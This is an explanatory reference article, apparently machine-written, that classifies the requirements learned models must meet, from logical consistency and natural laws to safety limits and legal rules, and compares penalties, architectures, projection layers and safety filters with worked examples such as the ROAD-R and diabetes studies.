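# Natural laws, safety limits and legal rules that must be built into learned models: a classification of applications

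## Learned models and requirements that come from outside the data

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data or rewards rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Learned models forecast the weather, propose new molecules, plan the paths of cars and score loan applicants. Most of these jobs come with conditions that were known before any data were collected and that hold whatever the data look like. Air does not vanish between one hour of a forecast and the next, a power line can carry only so much current, a driver has to stop for a school bus that is letting children off, and in some places a person can demand that a company erase their records. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to add existing knowledge to learning, points out that a model built from data alone may fail to meet constraints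 set by natural laws or by regulatory and security guidelines.

### How fitting works

Take a detector for a self-driving car, reduced to the bare minimum. It receives a picture of a traffic light and gives labels, and only two labels exist, "red" and "green". To build it, people collect example pictures and write the right label next to each. The detector itself is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters; change the parameters and the same picture yields different labels. A loss function turns each mistake into a number, larger for worse mistakes. Fitting (or training) is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over the examples as small as possible:

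average loss = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th picture, yᵢ is its correct label, θ is the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) is the detector's output for that picture, and ℓ is the loss. The computer repeatedly adjusts θ slightly to lower the average loss.

Training a model to minimise its average loss over a set of examples is called empirical risk minimisation. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes it as central to modern learning. The average over the examples serves as an estimate of the average over all the cases the model will meet later. Classical theory shows that, under mild conditions, the two are close once there are enough examples, but this guarantee covers only the average loss.

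The formula contains pictures, labels, parameters and a loss. It does not include the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once unless somebody builds the rule into one of these parts. A detector can still learn the pattern indirectly, because no correct example carries both labels. But detectors of this kind usually compute a separate score between 0 and 1 for each label and assign every label whose score passes a threshold, say 0.5. A blurred picture that scores 0.6 for red and 0.55 for green therefore gets both labels, and a loss that treats each label separately adds no penalty for the combination.

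### Requirements, constraints and admissible outputs

A requirement is a condition that a model, its outputs or its use must meet regardless of what is in the training data. A constraint is a requirement written in a form that a computer can check. The requirement that a traffic light never show red and green together is easy to write as a constraint, not (red and green), but "drive with due care" is hard to write as one.

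An output is admissible for an input x if it meets every constraint for that input, and C(x) denotes the set of all admissible outputs. The toy traffic-light detector has four possible answers (neither label, red, green, both), and C(x) contains the first three for every picture. In other applications, C(x) often changes with the input. For example, the admissible paths for a robot depend on where the obstacles are.

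An admissible answer can still be wrong. If the detector outputs "red" when the light is green, its answer is incorrect but lies in C(x). Constraints remove answers that cannot be right or must not occur, but many ordinary errors remain possible.

The violation rate is the share of outputs, or of encounters with something like a stopped school bus, in which the model breaks at least one constraint. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured it on 22 driving videos in which every road user and traffic light has a box around it, with 243 constraints on the 41 labels that a box can carry. The labels allow about two trillion combinations, of which roughly five million satisfy the constraints. Six detectors trained in the ordinary way broke at least one constraint more than 90% of the time at every threshold tried, and 99% of the time at the highest. The traffic-light example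 comes from this study, in which all six detectors reported some traffic light as both red and green.

The 90% figure is probably less serious than it sounds. A box with no label breaks two of the constraints, which require an agent and a location, so part of the figure may come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones.

The rate of violations also depends on what is counted. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict each person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period cannot be lower than the risk over a shorter one. Logistic regression and random forests, two long-established methods, broke this rule for around 20% of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, broke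 it for over 99%. Each patient received ten predictions, and a patient was counted if the predicted risk fell even once as the period lengthened. The rate would be lower for the same models if it were calculated per pair of neighbouring years.

C(x) describes single outputs, so it cannot express every requirement. For example, a fairness rule may require a model's average error within a group of people to stay below a limit. No single decision can satisfy or break such a rule. Chamon and colleagues write it as a condition on an average over the group. Because nobody has data on the whole group, developers can only estimate from a sample whether the model complies. A duty to erase someone's data applies to the model itself, regardless of its outputs.

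### Five places where a requirement can enter

Von Rueden and colleagues distinguish four stages of model-building at which developers can bring in knowledge: the training data, the choice of model structure, the learning algorithm and the finished model's output. Engineers who work on machines that move add one more, outside the model altogether. With the traffic light as the example, the five look like this:

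1. The training data: developers add, correct or remove examples so that the examples respect the rule, for instance by fixing every picture that an annotator labelled both red and green.
2. The loss: developers add a penalty that grows with the violation, such as the red score times the green score times some weight. This is a soft constraint, which makes violations costly in training but not impossible.
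3. The architecture, meaning the fixed structure of the model's formula: developers choose a structure that cannot express the forbidden answer, here a single three-way choice between "red", "green" and "neither".
4. A final output step: a last computation replaces an inadmissible answer by the nearest admissible one, which is called projection, so that of red at 0.6 and green at 0.55 only red survives.
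5. A separate component around the model: a safety filter checks each action that the system proposes and replaces an unsafe one before the machine carries it out. The detector still reports red and green, the planning software proposes to drive on, and the filter brakes.

An architecture or an output step that leaves the model no inadmissible output to give is a hard constraint.

### Which of them give a guarantee

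Training data that satisfy a constraint do not guarantee that the model's predictions will. The ROAD-R experiment is a good test of this because Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only those constraints that every correct label in the dataset satisfied. The detectors were therefore trained without counterexamples, but their predictions still violated the constraints.

Soft constraints give no guarantee either. In the same experiment, the researchers tried three ways of turning the logical rules into a penalty, each with weights of 1, 10 and 100, and none significantly reduced the number of inadmissible outputs. A penalty is one term in a sum, so lower error in the other terms can offset it. Chamon and colleagues point out that the classical theory covers the sum of loss and penalty, not the requirement that the penalty represents. Developers therefore have to find the weights by trial and error.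 According to *SLP-ProbHard* (2026), penalties can be useful, but they still leave a trade-off over the weight and cannot in general guarantee zero violations.

Much of this criticism comes from people proposing hard-constraint methods, who may understate the advantages of penalties. Penalties work for almost any rule that can be written as a smooth formula, and they add no computation after training. They may be enough if an occasional violation is tolerable.

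Building a requirement into a model's architecture gives the strongest guarantee where it works. A detector with a single three-way output cannot report red and green together, even on a picture very unlike those it was trained on. But few requirements are this simple, and Chamon and colleagues consider the approach typically impractical for modern systems because of their scale and opacity.

An output step can handle more complicated rules, but its guarantee holds only if an admissible answer exists and the computer can find the nearest one in the time available. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) presents a projection layer for sets C(x) that are non-empty and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two admissible points stays inside the set. The layer approaches the nearest admissible point in rounds. After a finite number of rounds, it meets the equations among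 the constraints exactly but the inequalities only approximately, and more rounds can make the remaining error as small as desired. For constraints that involve curved relations, *HardNet++* (2026) similarly guarantees violations below any chosen tolerance, provided that certain regularity conditions hold.

Red-and-green labels do not form a convex set, so ROAD-R uses a logic solver that flips as few labels as possible. No known method solves this problem quickly in the worst case, but with 243 constraints the solver took around a millisecond, and the violation rate fell to zero. The correction slightly reduced accuracy in all six detectors. Weighting each flip by how reliable the detector was on that label eliminated this loss.

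Safety filters come from control engineering, and *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the field. A typical filter has a monitor that tracks the machine's state, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when the fallback takes over (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026). One advantage is that the learned model doesn't have to change, so a company can put a filter around a model it has bought but cannot inspect or retrain.

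However, the guarantee now depends on everything the filter relies on. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, these dependencies include fresh sensor readings, a valid model of how the machine moves and commands that the machine can execute. Too long a delay in perception can void the guarantee. For example, if a truck's position reaches the filter half a second late, the filter checks for safety using the truck's old position. Exact methods for working out which states are safe also quickly become impractical, because the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the machine, and approximations may weaken the guarantee.

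Every hard constraint and every filter depends on somebody having written down the right constraints. Giunchiglia and colleagues acknowledge that their 243 constraints are not complete. They left out "it is not possible to both move towards and move away" because annotators' mistakes meant that some labels in the dataset violated it. A corrected detector with a violation rate of zero can therefore still report that a car is approaching and receding at the same time.

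### Preferences, accuracy targets and hints

People attach many wishes to a model, and only some of them are requirements.

A preference ranks outputs that are all acceptable. For example, passengers like gentle braking, but a planner may give up some gentleness for a shorter trip. Grontas and colleagues make the same distinction, using constraints for required behaviour and the objective for desired behaviour, and their method never trades one against the other. A soft constraint allows that trade because it only penalises violations, so in effect it turns a requirement into a preference.

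An accuracy target, such as "95% of lights labelled correctly", concerns an average, so a detector can meet it and still report red and green together in the remaining 5%. Neither experiment supports the idea that violations fall as accuracy rises. In ROAD-R the more accurate detectors did not have fewer violations, and in the diabetes study the random forest, the least accurate model at the five-year mark, had the fewest. Usage varies, and Giunchiglia and colleagues, who argue for requirements, count good performance as one of them. Separating accuracy from requirements is useful in practice because, as Chamon and colleagues observe, a classifier that has to be fair is of no use if it fails the fairness requirement, however accurate it is.

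Hints are the easiest to confuse with requirements, because the same piece of knowledge can serve as either. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) lists several motives for adding knowledge to a model, including better performance, less need for data, and conformity with the knowledge. That traffic lights usually hang above the road is a hint for the detector. It may speed up learning, but it would be good if the finished detector also found a light lying on the ground after a crash. The penalties in ROAD-R also ended up as hints. With one of them, the accuracy score of one detector rose from 30.78 to 31.78 out of 100, while the violations stayed about the same.

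One can tell the two apart by asking whether a good model could ever break the rule. The ROAD-R list leaves out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because that is a rule for pedestrians, who do not always follow it. A detector that could report pedestrians only at crossings would miss those who step into the road elsewhere.

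## Six classes of requirement and how to tell them apart

The requirements that remain after setting aside preferences, accuracy targets and hints still differ a good deal, though the differences may not affect an algorithm. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores and Chen, 2025) lists physical laws, fairness requirements and safety limits together as hard constraints, because its method only needs the constraints to be linear. The differences do matter to people who have to find out where a rule comes from, whether anyone may waive it and what to do when a court interprets it differently.

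### What the published schemes sort by

Von Rueden and colleagues sort knowledge by its source, its form and the stage of model-building at which it enters. The four sources are the natural sciences, the social sciences, expert knowledge and world knowledge, which means facts that almost everyone knows, such as that birds have feathers. The eight forms include equations, logic rules, simulation results and knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts and the relations between them. For example, the rule that deeper water in a lake is at least as dense as shallower water comes from the natural sciences, takes the form of an inequality and can enter as a penalty in the loss.

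The survey's four sources do not include law, although its introduction mentions regulatory guidelines. The omission seems to follow from the survey's definition of knowledge as validated information about how things are related. A parliament enacts a statute without validating it by experiment, and the statute stays in force even when people break it. The scheme also mixes requirements with hints, such as a cancer surgeon's experience that patients with larger tumours tend to have more affected lymph nodes.

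In *A conceptual model for leaving the data-centric approach in machine learning*, Scher, Geiger and colleagues (2023) instead separate the dataset from the "worldview", a statement of how things ought to be whatever the data show. The worldview can be as broad as "energy is conserved" or "sex must play no part in hiring". Developers translate this model-independent statement into constraints specific to the model and the application.

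Their most useful observation concerns data that conflict with a natural law or a norm. If sensor readings from a closed system show energy leaking away, something is wrong with the readings, because the system itself obeyed the law. If hiring records show that a company favoured men over equally qualified women, the records may be accurate, because it was the recruiters who broke the norm. A model that fits those records well will break it too.

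Fairness norms can also contradict one another. Scher and colleagues note that if fewer women than men apply for a job, nobody can select equal numbers of both and also accept both at equal rates. If 100 men and 50 women apply for 30 places, selecting equal numbers means accepting 15 of each, which is 15% of the men and 30% of the women. Accepting them at equal rates means selecting 20 men and 10 women. Someone has to choose between these norms, and that choice is part of the worldview.

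The scheme leaves out the authority behind a requirement. Scher and colleagues correctly write that it makes no difference to the algorithm whether a legal rule lies behind the worldview, but a company can abandon its own ethical aim, while it must still obey a statute. Their two worked examples, physics and fairness, are also of little help in classifying the current limit of a power line. The current can exceed the limit, so the limit is not a natural law, and it is hardly a moral value either.

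Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey that has not been through peer review, deal with world models, which are learned models that predict what will happen after each possible action. They divide the laws that such predictions must respect into four regimes:

- Physical: objects do not pass through one another.
- Digital: a program accepts only the calls that its interface defines.
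- Social: people have beliefs, make promises and follow norms.
- Scientific: the mechanisms are only partly known, as in protein folding.

The regimes differ in how one detects a breach. A physics engine can check a predicted collision, and running a program shows whether a prediction about its behavior is right, but checking a scientific prediction usually requires laboratory or observational data. The scheme classifies what a model must predict, which can differ from what a machine must do. For example, a realistic traffic simulation includes drivers who run red lights, even though an automated car should stop at them.

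The thesis by Francobaldi (2026), in *SMILE*, comes closer to a classification of requirements. It distinguishes domain alignment, where a model conforms to the workings of its environment, from human alignment, where it conforms to people's values and norms. Human alignment takes in safety practice, ethics and regulation all at once. Francobaldi also offers a general formula:

for all inputs x₁, …, xₖ: Q(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ R(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

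Here f is the model, Q is a condition on its inputs and R is a condition on its outputs. For a fair hiring model, Q could be "these two applicants differ only in race" and R "their scores differ by at most ε". He acknowledges that differential equations, fairness measured over whole groups, explainability and privacy do not fit the formula. The formula therefore cannot express many legal duties.

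*Harness as an Asset* (2026) sorts requirements into three groups: physical laws, regulatory and legal rules, and mathematical and logical rules. It puts the capital requirements for banks in the mathematical group, presumably because they are easy to write as formulas. They belong with the regulatory and legal rules, because a supervisor enforces them and a bank can break them without making a mathematical error.

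The research is split along similar lines. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2022) review 163 papers and state that trustworthy applications must comply with both legal rules and physical laws. They place 38 of the papers under quality, security, ethics and assessment, and 19 under physics-informed and knowledge-based methods, but they do not classify the requirements themselves.

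### The six classes

The six classes below sort requirements by what makes them binding, which none of these schemes does. The classes and their order are this reference's own and are not established in the field. They run roughly from requirements that nobody can change to those that a legislature can change.

1. **Consistency by logic or definition.** The requirement follows from what the terms mean. The rule for diabetes predictions belongs here, because a ten-year risk includes the five-year risk.
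2. **Natural laws.** The world always conforms to them, and only a description of the world, such as a forecast, can fail to. This class joins the physical and scientific regimes of Chu and colleagues, which differ in how people check a prediction.
3. **Operating and safety limits.** Beyond these bounds, equipment fails or somebody gets hurt. A breach is physically possible.
4. **Conduct law.** This is law that tells whoever acts what to do or not to do, as traffic law does.
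5. **Laws on decisions about individuals.** They protect the person whose loan, job or benefit is at stake, and may cover the reasons and the procedure as well as the result.
6. **Laws on what a model may store or produce.** They apply to the contents of the model itself or to the material that it generates.

| Class | Application | Sample requirement | Mathematical or legal form | Consequence of a breach |
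|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic or definition | Predicting diabetes | Risk does not fall as the period lengthens | r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r₁₀ | A result that cannot be right, and loss of trust |
| Natural laws | Weather forecasting | Air neither appears nor vanishes | Change of mass in a region = inflow − outflow | An impossible forecast |
| Operating and safety limits | Running a power grid | Current stays within the line's rating | \|I\| ≤ I_max | An overheated line, possibly an outage |
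| Conduct law | Self-driving cars | Stop for a school bus that is letting children off | A statutory duty; as a constraint: bus stopped with signals on ⇒ do not pass | Danger to children, penalties, liability |
| Decisions about individuals | Scoring loan applicants | Do not treat an applicant worse because of sex | A statutory ban; one possible measure: \|approval rate of women − approval rate of men\| ≤ ε | Harm to the applicant, legal claims |
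| Storage and production | A model trained on personal records | Erase a person's data on request | A statutory right; one possible test: the model behaves as if it had never seen the data | An order to delete, penalties |

Programs that generate artificial records, for use where real ones are scarce or private, can break even simple constraints of logic and definition, such as the rule that a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level must be at least as high as the lowest. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) tested five such programs in *Beyond the convexity assumption*. In 13 of 25 cases, more than half of the generated records broke the constraints, and in five cases all of them did. A built-in layer that moves each record to admissible values removed every violation and made the records more useful for training other models.

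That last benefit is not guaranteed. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, repaired records after generation and likewise found no remaining violations of the constraints they checked. The records became more useful on four of seven datasets and slightly less useful on the other three.

### Four questions

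Four questions separate the classes: what makes the requirement binding, whether it can be violated in practice, whether the recorded data satisfy it, and whether it can change after training.

| Class | What makes it binding? | Can the world break it? | Do the records obey it? | Can it change after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic or definition | The meaning of the terms | No | Yes, apart from recording errors | Only if somebody redefines a term |
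| Natural laws | How the world works | No | Yes, apart from measurement errors | No, though knowledge of them can improve |
| Operating and safety limits | The damage that follows | Yes | Mostly, because operators avoid breaches | Yes, with wear, weather or the patient |
| Conduct law | A legal duty on whoever acts | Yes | Only in part | Yes, by amendment or at the next road sign |
| Decisions about individuals | A legal protection for the person affected | Yes | Often not | Yes, by statute or court ruling |
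| Storage and production | A legal limit on data or content | Yes | Holding the records may itself be the breach | Yes, even through one person's request |

Deciding what makes a rule binding requires knowledge from outside the data. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their constraints with an online shop's order table. The subtotal equals the unit price times the quantity, delivery comes no earlier than the order, each ZIP code belongs to one state, and paid digital goods are delivered by email, download or in-app. A program can check all four rules in the same way, but the ZIP rule is a postal convention and the rule on digital goods is the shop's own policy. In their system, a language model proposes rules, and the system keeps those that at most 0.5% of the real rows violate. A rule can pass this test because it is true by definition or only because the shop has happened to follow it so far.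 For example, if express parcels had so far gone to only two states, a rule restricting them to those states would also pass.

One can test whether the world can break a rule by trying to imagine an accurate record of a violation. This test identifies some rules that are mistaken for natural laws. Francobaldi gives the example of a model that predicts how much longer a machine will last. The prediction should never rise over time, because the machine's condition only deteriorates. But a mechanic can replace a worn bearing, so the rule holds only between repairs. Conservation of energy must also be applied carefully. A swinging pendulum loses energy to the air, so a model that had to keep the pendulum's own energy constant would be wrong about every real pendulum.

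How to read a test score depends on whether the records obey the requirement. Francobaldi expects enforcing a requirement to improve accuracy when the records obey it, especially if data are scarce or noisy. He expects accuracy to fall when the records violate it, as biased hiring records do, because a model scores higher on the test by copying the discrimination. A lower score on such records is therefore poor evidence that the fairer model is worse at picking good candidates. Even when the requirement is logical, the records may need cleaning. Giunchiglia and colleagues find it odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and then correct its outputs when they match those labels.

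Rules that change after training are better kept out of the model's architecture. If a city lowers a speed limit, a safety filter that reads limits from a map needs a new map, but a model with the old limit built into its structure needs retraining or replacement. A fixed architecture is ideal for a requirement that will never change, such as an ordering of two risks that cannot reverse.

### Hard cases

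A posted speed limit is conduct law because drivers can exceed it, recordings of human driving show that they do, and the authorities can change it. But friction also limits speed. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on driving rules, treats German traffic regulations and safety principles based on speed and friction as separate sources of rules. On a flat curve of radius r, a car can hold its path only up to a speed of about √(μgr), where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a radius of 50 metres, that speed is about 71 km/h on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and 44 km/h on a slippery one (μ = 0.3). If the posted limit is 50 km/h, the legal limit is therefore the lower of the two on the dry road, while the friction limit is lower on the slippery one.

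The friction formula belongs to two classes, depending on how the model uses it. If a model predicts that a car will round the slippery curve at 60 km/h, the prediction violates a natural law. A model that steers a car into the curve at that speed violates a safety limit, because the car can enter the curve but will then slide off the road.

**A maximum drug dose.** Francobaldi gives a safe range for medical doses as an example of a bound on a model's output, l ≤ f(x) ≤ u, with the same l and u for every input. The maximum is a safety limit rather than a law of biology, because a larger dose can be given but would do harm. Constant bounds are often too crude, since a dose that suits one patient may harm another whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. His more general form, Ax ≤ b ⇒ C·f(x) ≤ d, can set a lower maximum for patients whose measurements x fall in a given range. The requirement that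 a dose can't be negative belongs to a different class, because it follows from the definition of a dose.

**Option prices without riskless profit.** A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. Suppose that options with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 14, 10 and 5. A trader who buys one at 90 and one at 110 and sells two at 100 receives 1 immediately. On the final date the package pays between 0 and 10 and can never lose money, so the trader has a riskless profit. To rule this out, prices C(K) at evenly spaced strikes must satisfy

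C(90) − 2·C(100) + C(110) ≥ 0

and these prices give −1. *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "law manifold" for the set of outputs that satisfy such rules, and applies it equally to physical equations. The mathematics is indeed similar, but real quotes can break the rule for a while, for instance when one of the three is out of date or when trading costs would eat up the profit. It is therefore not a natural law. For a model that computes theoretical values, it belongs with logic and definition: such a value is a discounted average of possible payoffs, and an average of payoffs that are never negative cannot be negative. For a bank that trades at the prices its model quotes, it works as an operating limit, since other traders can take the bank's money.

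**A standard that a regulator has made compulsory.** Francobaldi writes that an autonomous driving system must adhere to ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Publishing a standard doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, so the "must" has to come from a contract, commercial pressure or a law. Once a regulator makes the standard compulsory, it becomes conduct law for the manufacturer, and an engineer with a good reason to deviate needs permission. If the standard contains a maximum cable temperature, that figure also remains a safety limit, because the cable would melt at the same temperature even if the regulator withdrew the rule.

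Some standards apply to how developers work, not to a model's outputs. IEC 62304 governs how companies develop and maintain medical software, so developers can violate it even if every diagnosis the software makes is correct.

Two kinds of requirement fit the six classes badly. The interface rules in the digital regime of Chu and colleagues are definitions, but unlike the rules of arithmetic, they can change with the next software update. Ethical norms that aren't backed by law have no class. A company may treat its promise of fairness as a requirement, but only its will to keep the promise, or perhaps a contract, makes it binding.

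### Several classes in one application

A self-driving car must meet requirements from at least five of the classes. Its labels must not contradict one another, its predictions of movement must obey mechanics, its planned braking must stay within the grip of the tyres, it must follow traffic law, and its recordings of passers-by may come under data-protection law. Often some action meets all the constraints, so there is no need to rank them and the task is to find that action.

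Finding it can still be difficult, because repairing one violation may create another. If a program cuts a subtotal to a customer's credit limit of 500 and then recalculates it from ten items at 60, the subtotal returns to 600. Zhao and colleagues therefore repair equations before inequalities and keep the columns in the repaired equations fixed afterwards. When they reversed the two steps, violations they had already removed could return.

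When no output meets every constraint, some constraints must take priority over others. Logic and natural laws cannot be broken, so a vehicle cannot follow a plan that needs more friction than the road provides. The conflict is then among limits and laws that people can break, and no general ranking settles it. Some laws contain their own exceptions, such as permission to cross a solid line to avoid a collision. In the hiring example, where equal numbers and equal rates cannot both be met, a legislature, a court or the employer has to decide which one to require.

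Preferences should give way before any requirement does. *Harness as an Asset* describes clinical trials in which the rules on sample size and informed consent often conflict with the budget, the timetable and the supply of patients. A planning model that cannot satisfy the rules within the budget should report that no plan exists, and leave the sponsor to find more money or drop the trial. A car at speed does not have that option, because doing nothing is also an action. Its designers have to decide in advance what it does when every available action breaks a requirement.

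## Why fitting the data does not secure a requirement

Developers build a requirement into a model because they expect that fitting the data alone will not secure it. Five premises support this expectation. Training lowers the average error, but a requirement must hold in every case. Penalizing violations during training only produces a compromise between the rule and the data. Testing provides little information about rare violations. Even a low rate of violations adds up over long use. The data may themselves break the rule, lack the cases in which it matters, or have been collected before the rule existed. Each premise is open to a serious objection, and most of the experiments behind them used models that are now several years old.

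### A low average error and an impossible answer

Suppose that a patient's true risk of developing diabetes is 4.0% within five years and 4.4% within six, and a model estimates 4.3% and 4.2%. Both estimates are very accurate, within 0.3 percentage points of the truth, but the six-year risk cannot be lower than the five-year risk, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Errors this small barely raise the average loss, but they can break a rule when the correct answers are close to the limit it sets.

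A low error rate limits violations if the correct answer always meets the constraint. Every output that violates the constraint is then also wrong, so the violation rate cannot exceed the error rate. For example, a detector that gets the full set of labels right for 99.9% of boxes breaks the rules for at most 0.1% of them. By the same reasoning, a perfect model would need no constraints.

A model's error rate is a useful limit on how often it breaks a rule only where an output can be exactly right. An estimated risk is almost never exactly right, so the error rate counted this way is close to 100% and the limit is worthless. The ROAD-R detectors had to get 41 labels right at once, and they scored about 30 out of 100 for accuracy. The limit also holds only if the recorded answers obey the rule, which biased hiring records do not.

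### What a penalty settles for

Suppose a model estimates the market shares of all the firms in an industry. The shares add up to 1 by definition, but the records count some sales twice, so the recorded shares add up to 1.2. A developer adds a penalty for departing from 1. For the sum of the shares, y, training then minimises

(y − a)² + λ(y − b)²

where a = 1.2 is the recorded value, b = 1 is the required one and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum lies where the derivative, 2(y − a) + 2λ(y − b), is zero, which gives

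y = (a + λb) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10 the result is 11.2/11, or about 1.018. With λ = 100 it is about 1.002. The remaining gap is (a − b)/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

For many purposes 1.002 is close enough, and a developer can choose λ to suit the tolerance. A penalty can also produce exact compliance, because the gap comes from squaring the deviation. If the penalty is λ|y − b| instead, the minimum lies at exactly y = 1 for any λ of at least 0.4. The pull of the squared penalty becomes very weak close to the required value, whereas the pull of the absolute-value penalty stays constant.

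However, both objections concern the exact minimum on the training examples. Training usually stops near a minimum, and the penalty no longer applies once it has stopped. For a new patient or picture, the model computes its formula, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the output has the required value. In ROAD-R, for example, the penalties barely reduced the violations.

### Rare violations in tests and in long use

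If a model's true violation rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent test cases without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, for large n this gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test cases without a violation, the violation rate may still be as high as one in a thousand. To support a claim that the rate is at most one in a million, the developer needs three million cases without a violation, all from the same conditions as later use.

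A violation rate of one in a thousand is harmless only in some applications. If a system takes 1,000 independent steps, each with a 0.001 chance of violating a requirement, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This calculation assumes that violations are independent, but they often cluster because the same awkward situation persists for several steps. If they come in runs of ten, a run begins only once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of any violation in 1,000 steps drops to about 10%. The expected number of violations is still one. Clustering therefore helps when the first violation ends the task, as a crash does, but makes little difference when every violation does the same harm.

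The limits of testing also matter less if a program can check each output as it appears. Nobody has to estimate in advance how often a model will predict a lower six-year risk than five-year risk, because a program can compare the two for each patient. But a mechanism must then reject or repair the outputs that fail, and that mechanism is itself a way of building the requirement in, so fitting alone is still not enough. Checking outputs also doesn't help with requirements that nobody can check at the time, such as a duty to drive with due care.

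### What the records contain and what they leave out

Data can violate a requirement, even a logical one. The annotators of the ROAD-R videos marked some vehicles as both incoming and outgoing. Some weather records do not conserve mass or energy exactly, although the atmosphere does.

Records can also lack the cases that matter. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained models to recognise the disease from chest scans and took their healthy examples from a collection of children's scans. The models learned to tell adults from children, as Giunchiglia and colleagues recount. Further fitting to the same data could not have corrected the mistake, because the scans included no healthy adults.

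Data can also become outdated when the law changes. If a legislature in July extends the duty to stop for a school bus to drivers on the opposite side of the road, recordings from June will show those drivers lawfully passing the bus, and a model that fits the recordings correctly will learn the old rule.

Correcting labels, staging dangerous situations and deleting outdated recordings can improve the data. This is often worthwhile, and for some requirements it may be the cheapest measure. But it doesn't remove the other reasons a model can violate a requirement. The ROAD-R labels met every listed constraint, and the detectors still violated some of them.

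### ROAD-R and the diabetes study reconsidered

Both experiments concern consistency by logic or definition, and both predate 2025, so their violation rates describe the models of their time.

The ROAD-R detectors broke at least one rule in over 90% of predictions, but Giunchiglia and colleagues found that most predictions broke only about two of the 243. Two out of 243 is 0.8%, so a typical rule held more than 99% of the time. Small failure rates add up over many rules, just as they do over many steps. If each rule failed independently in 1% of predictions, 91% of predictions would break at least one (1 − 0.99²⁴³ ≈ 0.91).

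The violation rate rose as the researchers raised the threshold for assigning a label. Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid clashes between two labels, and a higher threshold cannot create a clash because it only removes labels. The rise must come from the other rules, which require some label to be present. At high thresholds, most violations are therefore probably missing labels rather than contradictions. The contradictions could be erratic. For example, one detector labelled a traffic light red in one frame of a video and both red and green in the next.

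The best constrained detector combined a penalty during training with a correction of the output. It had no violations and an accuracy of 31.81, against 30.78 for the same detector without constraints. Under a stricter test, in which the predicted boxes had to match the true ones more closely, it scored 17.27 against 15.98. The penalty produced nearly all of the improvement on the first measure, reaching 31.78 by itself, while the correction guaranteed that the output had no violations. The reported results are the best from several penalty weights and thresholds, which may slightly overstate the accuracy of the constrained versions. They are still good evidence that guaranteeing compliance need not reduce accuracy.

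The diabetes study used data on UK Biobank participants who were at least 40 and had no diabetes when they enrolled. Giunchiglia and colleagues gave the models the same 18 facts about each person that an existing risk calculator uses.

Logistic regression and random forests violated the requirement for about 20% of patients, and XGBoost and neural networks for over 99%. Each patient's ten predictions make nine pairs of neighbouring years. If the pairs were independent, which they are not quite, a 20% chance of at least one drop in predicted risk would correspond to a drop in 2.4% of pairs, and a 99% chance to a drop in 40%. Numbers in random order would drop in half of all pairs. So logistic regression and random forests nearly always put two neighbouring years in the right order, while XGBoost and neural networks did hardly better than chance. A likely reason is that the risk grows only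 slightly from one year to the next, so the noise in flexible models is larger than the increase.

The set-up contributed to this result. The researchers trained a separate model for each period, so nothing in the training connected the six-year risk with the five-year risk. A single model can avoid the problem by estimating, for each year k, the chance hₖ that a person who is still healthy falls ill in that year. The risk up to year k is then

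rₖ = rₖ₋₁ + (1 − rₖ₋₁) × hₖ

Since hₖ lies between 0 and 1, the risk can never fall. The study is therefore evidence that separately fitted models do not become consistent by themselves, but it does not prove that the rule is hard to satisfy. The researchers mention such special forms as a solution and concede that the direct harm from this inconsistency is probably limited. In the published reviews of the position paper by Giunchiglia and colleagues, one referee objected to its portrayal of developers as caring only about accuracy, since the paper itself cites work on fairness and robustness.

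### Artificial tables

There is more evidence on logic and definition from programs that generate artificial records, because researchers have tested many of them on many tables. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested five programs on six tables, each with between 4 and 31 known constraints. In 16 of the 30 combinations, more than half of the generated records broke at least one constraint. The table mattered more than the program. On web address data, fewer than 12% of records from each program broke a constraint, while on hospital data the figure was above 96% for four of the five programs.

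Their remedy is a layer that fixes the values of a record one after another. Each value must lie between a lower and an upper bound, which depend on the values already fixed:

new value = min(max(proposed value, lower bound), upper bound)

If a record's highest haemoglobin level is already set at 14 and the program produces 15 as the lowest, the layer reduces the 15 to 14. The layer derives in advance what the constraints imply together, so that the values set first always leave allowed values for later ones. For example, if the lowest level must exceed 5 and the highest must be at least as high as the lowest, the highest must also exceed 5.

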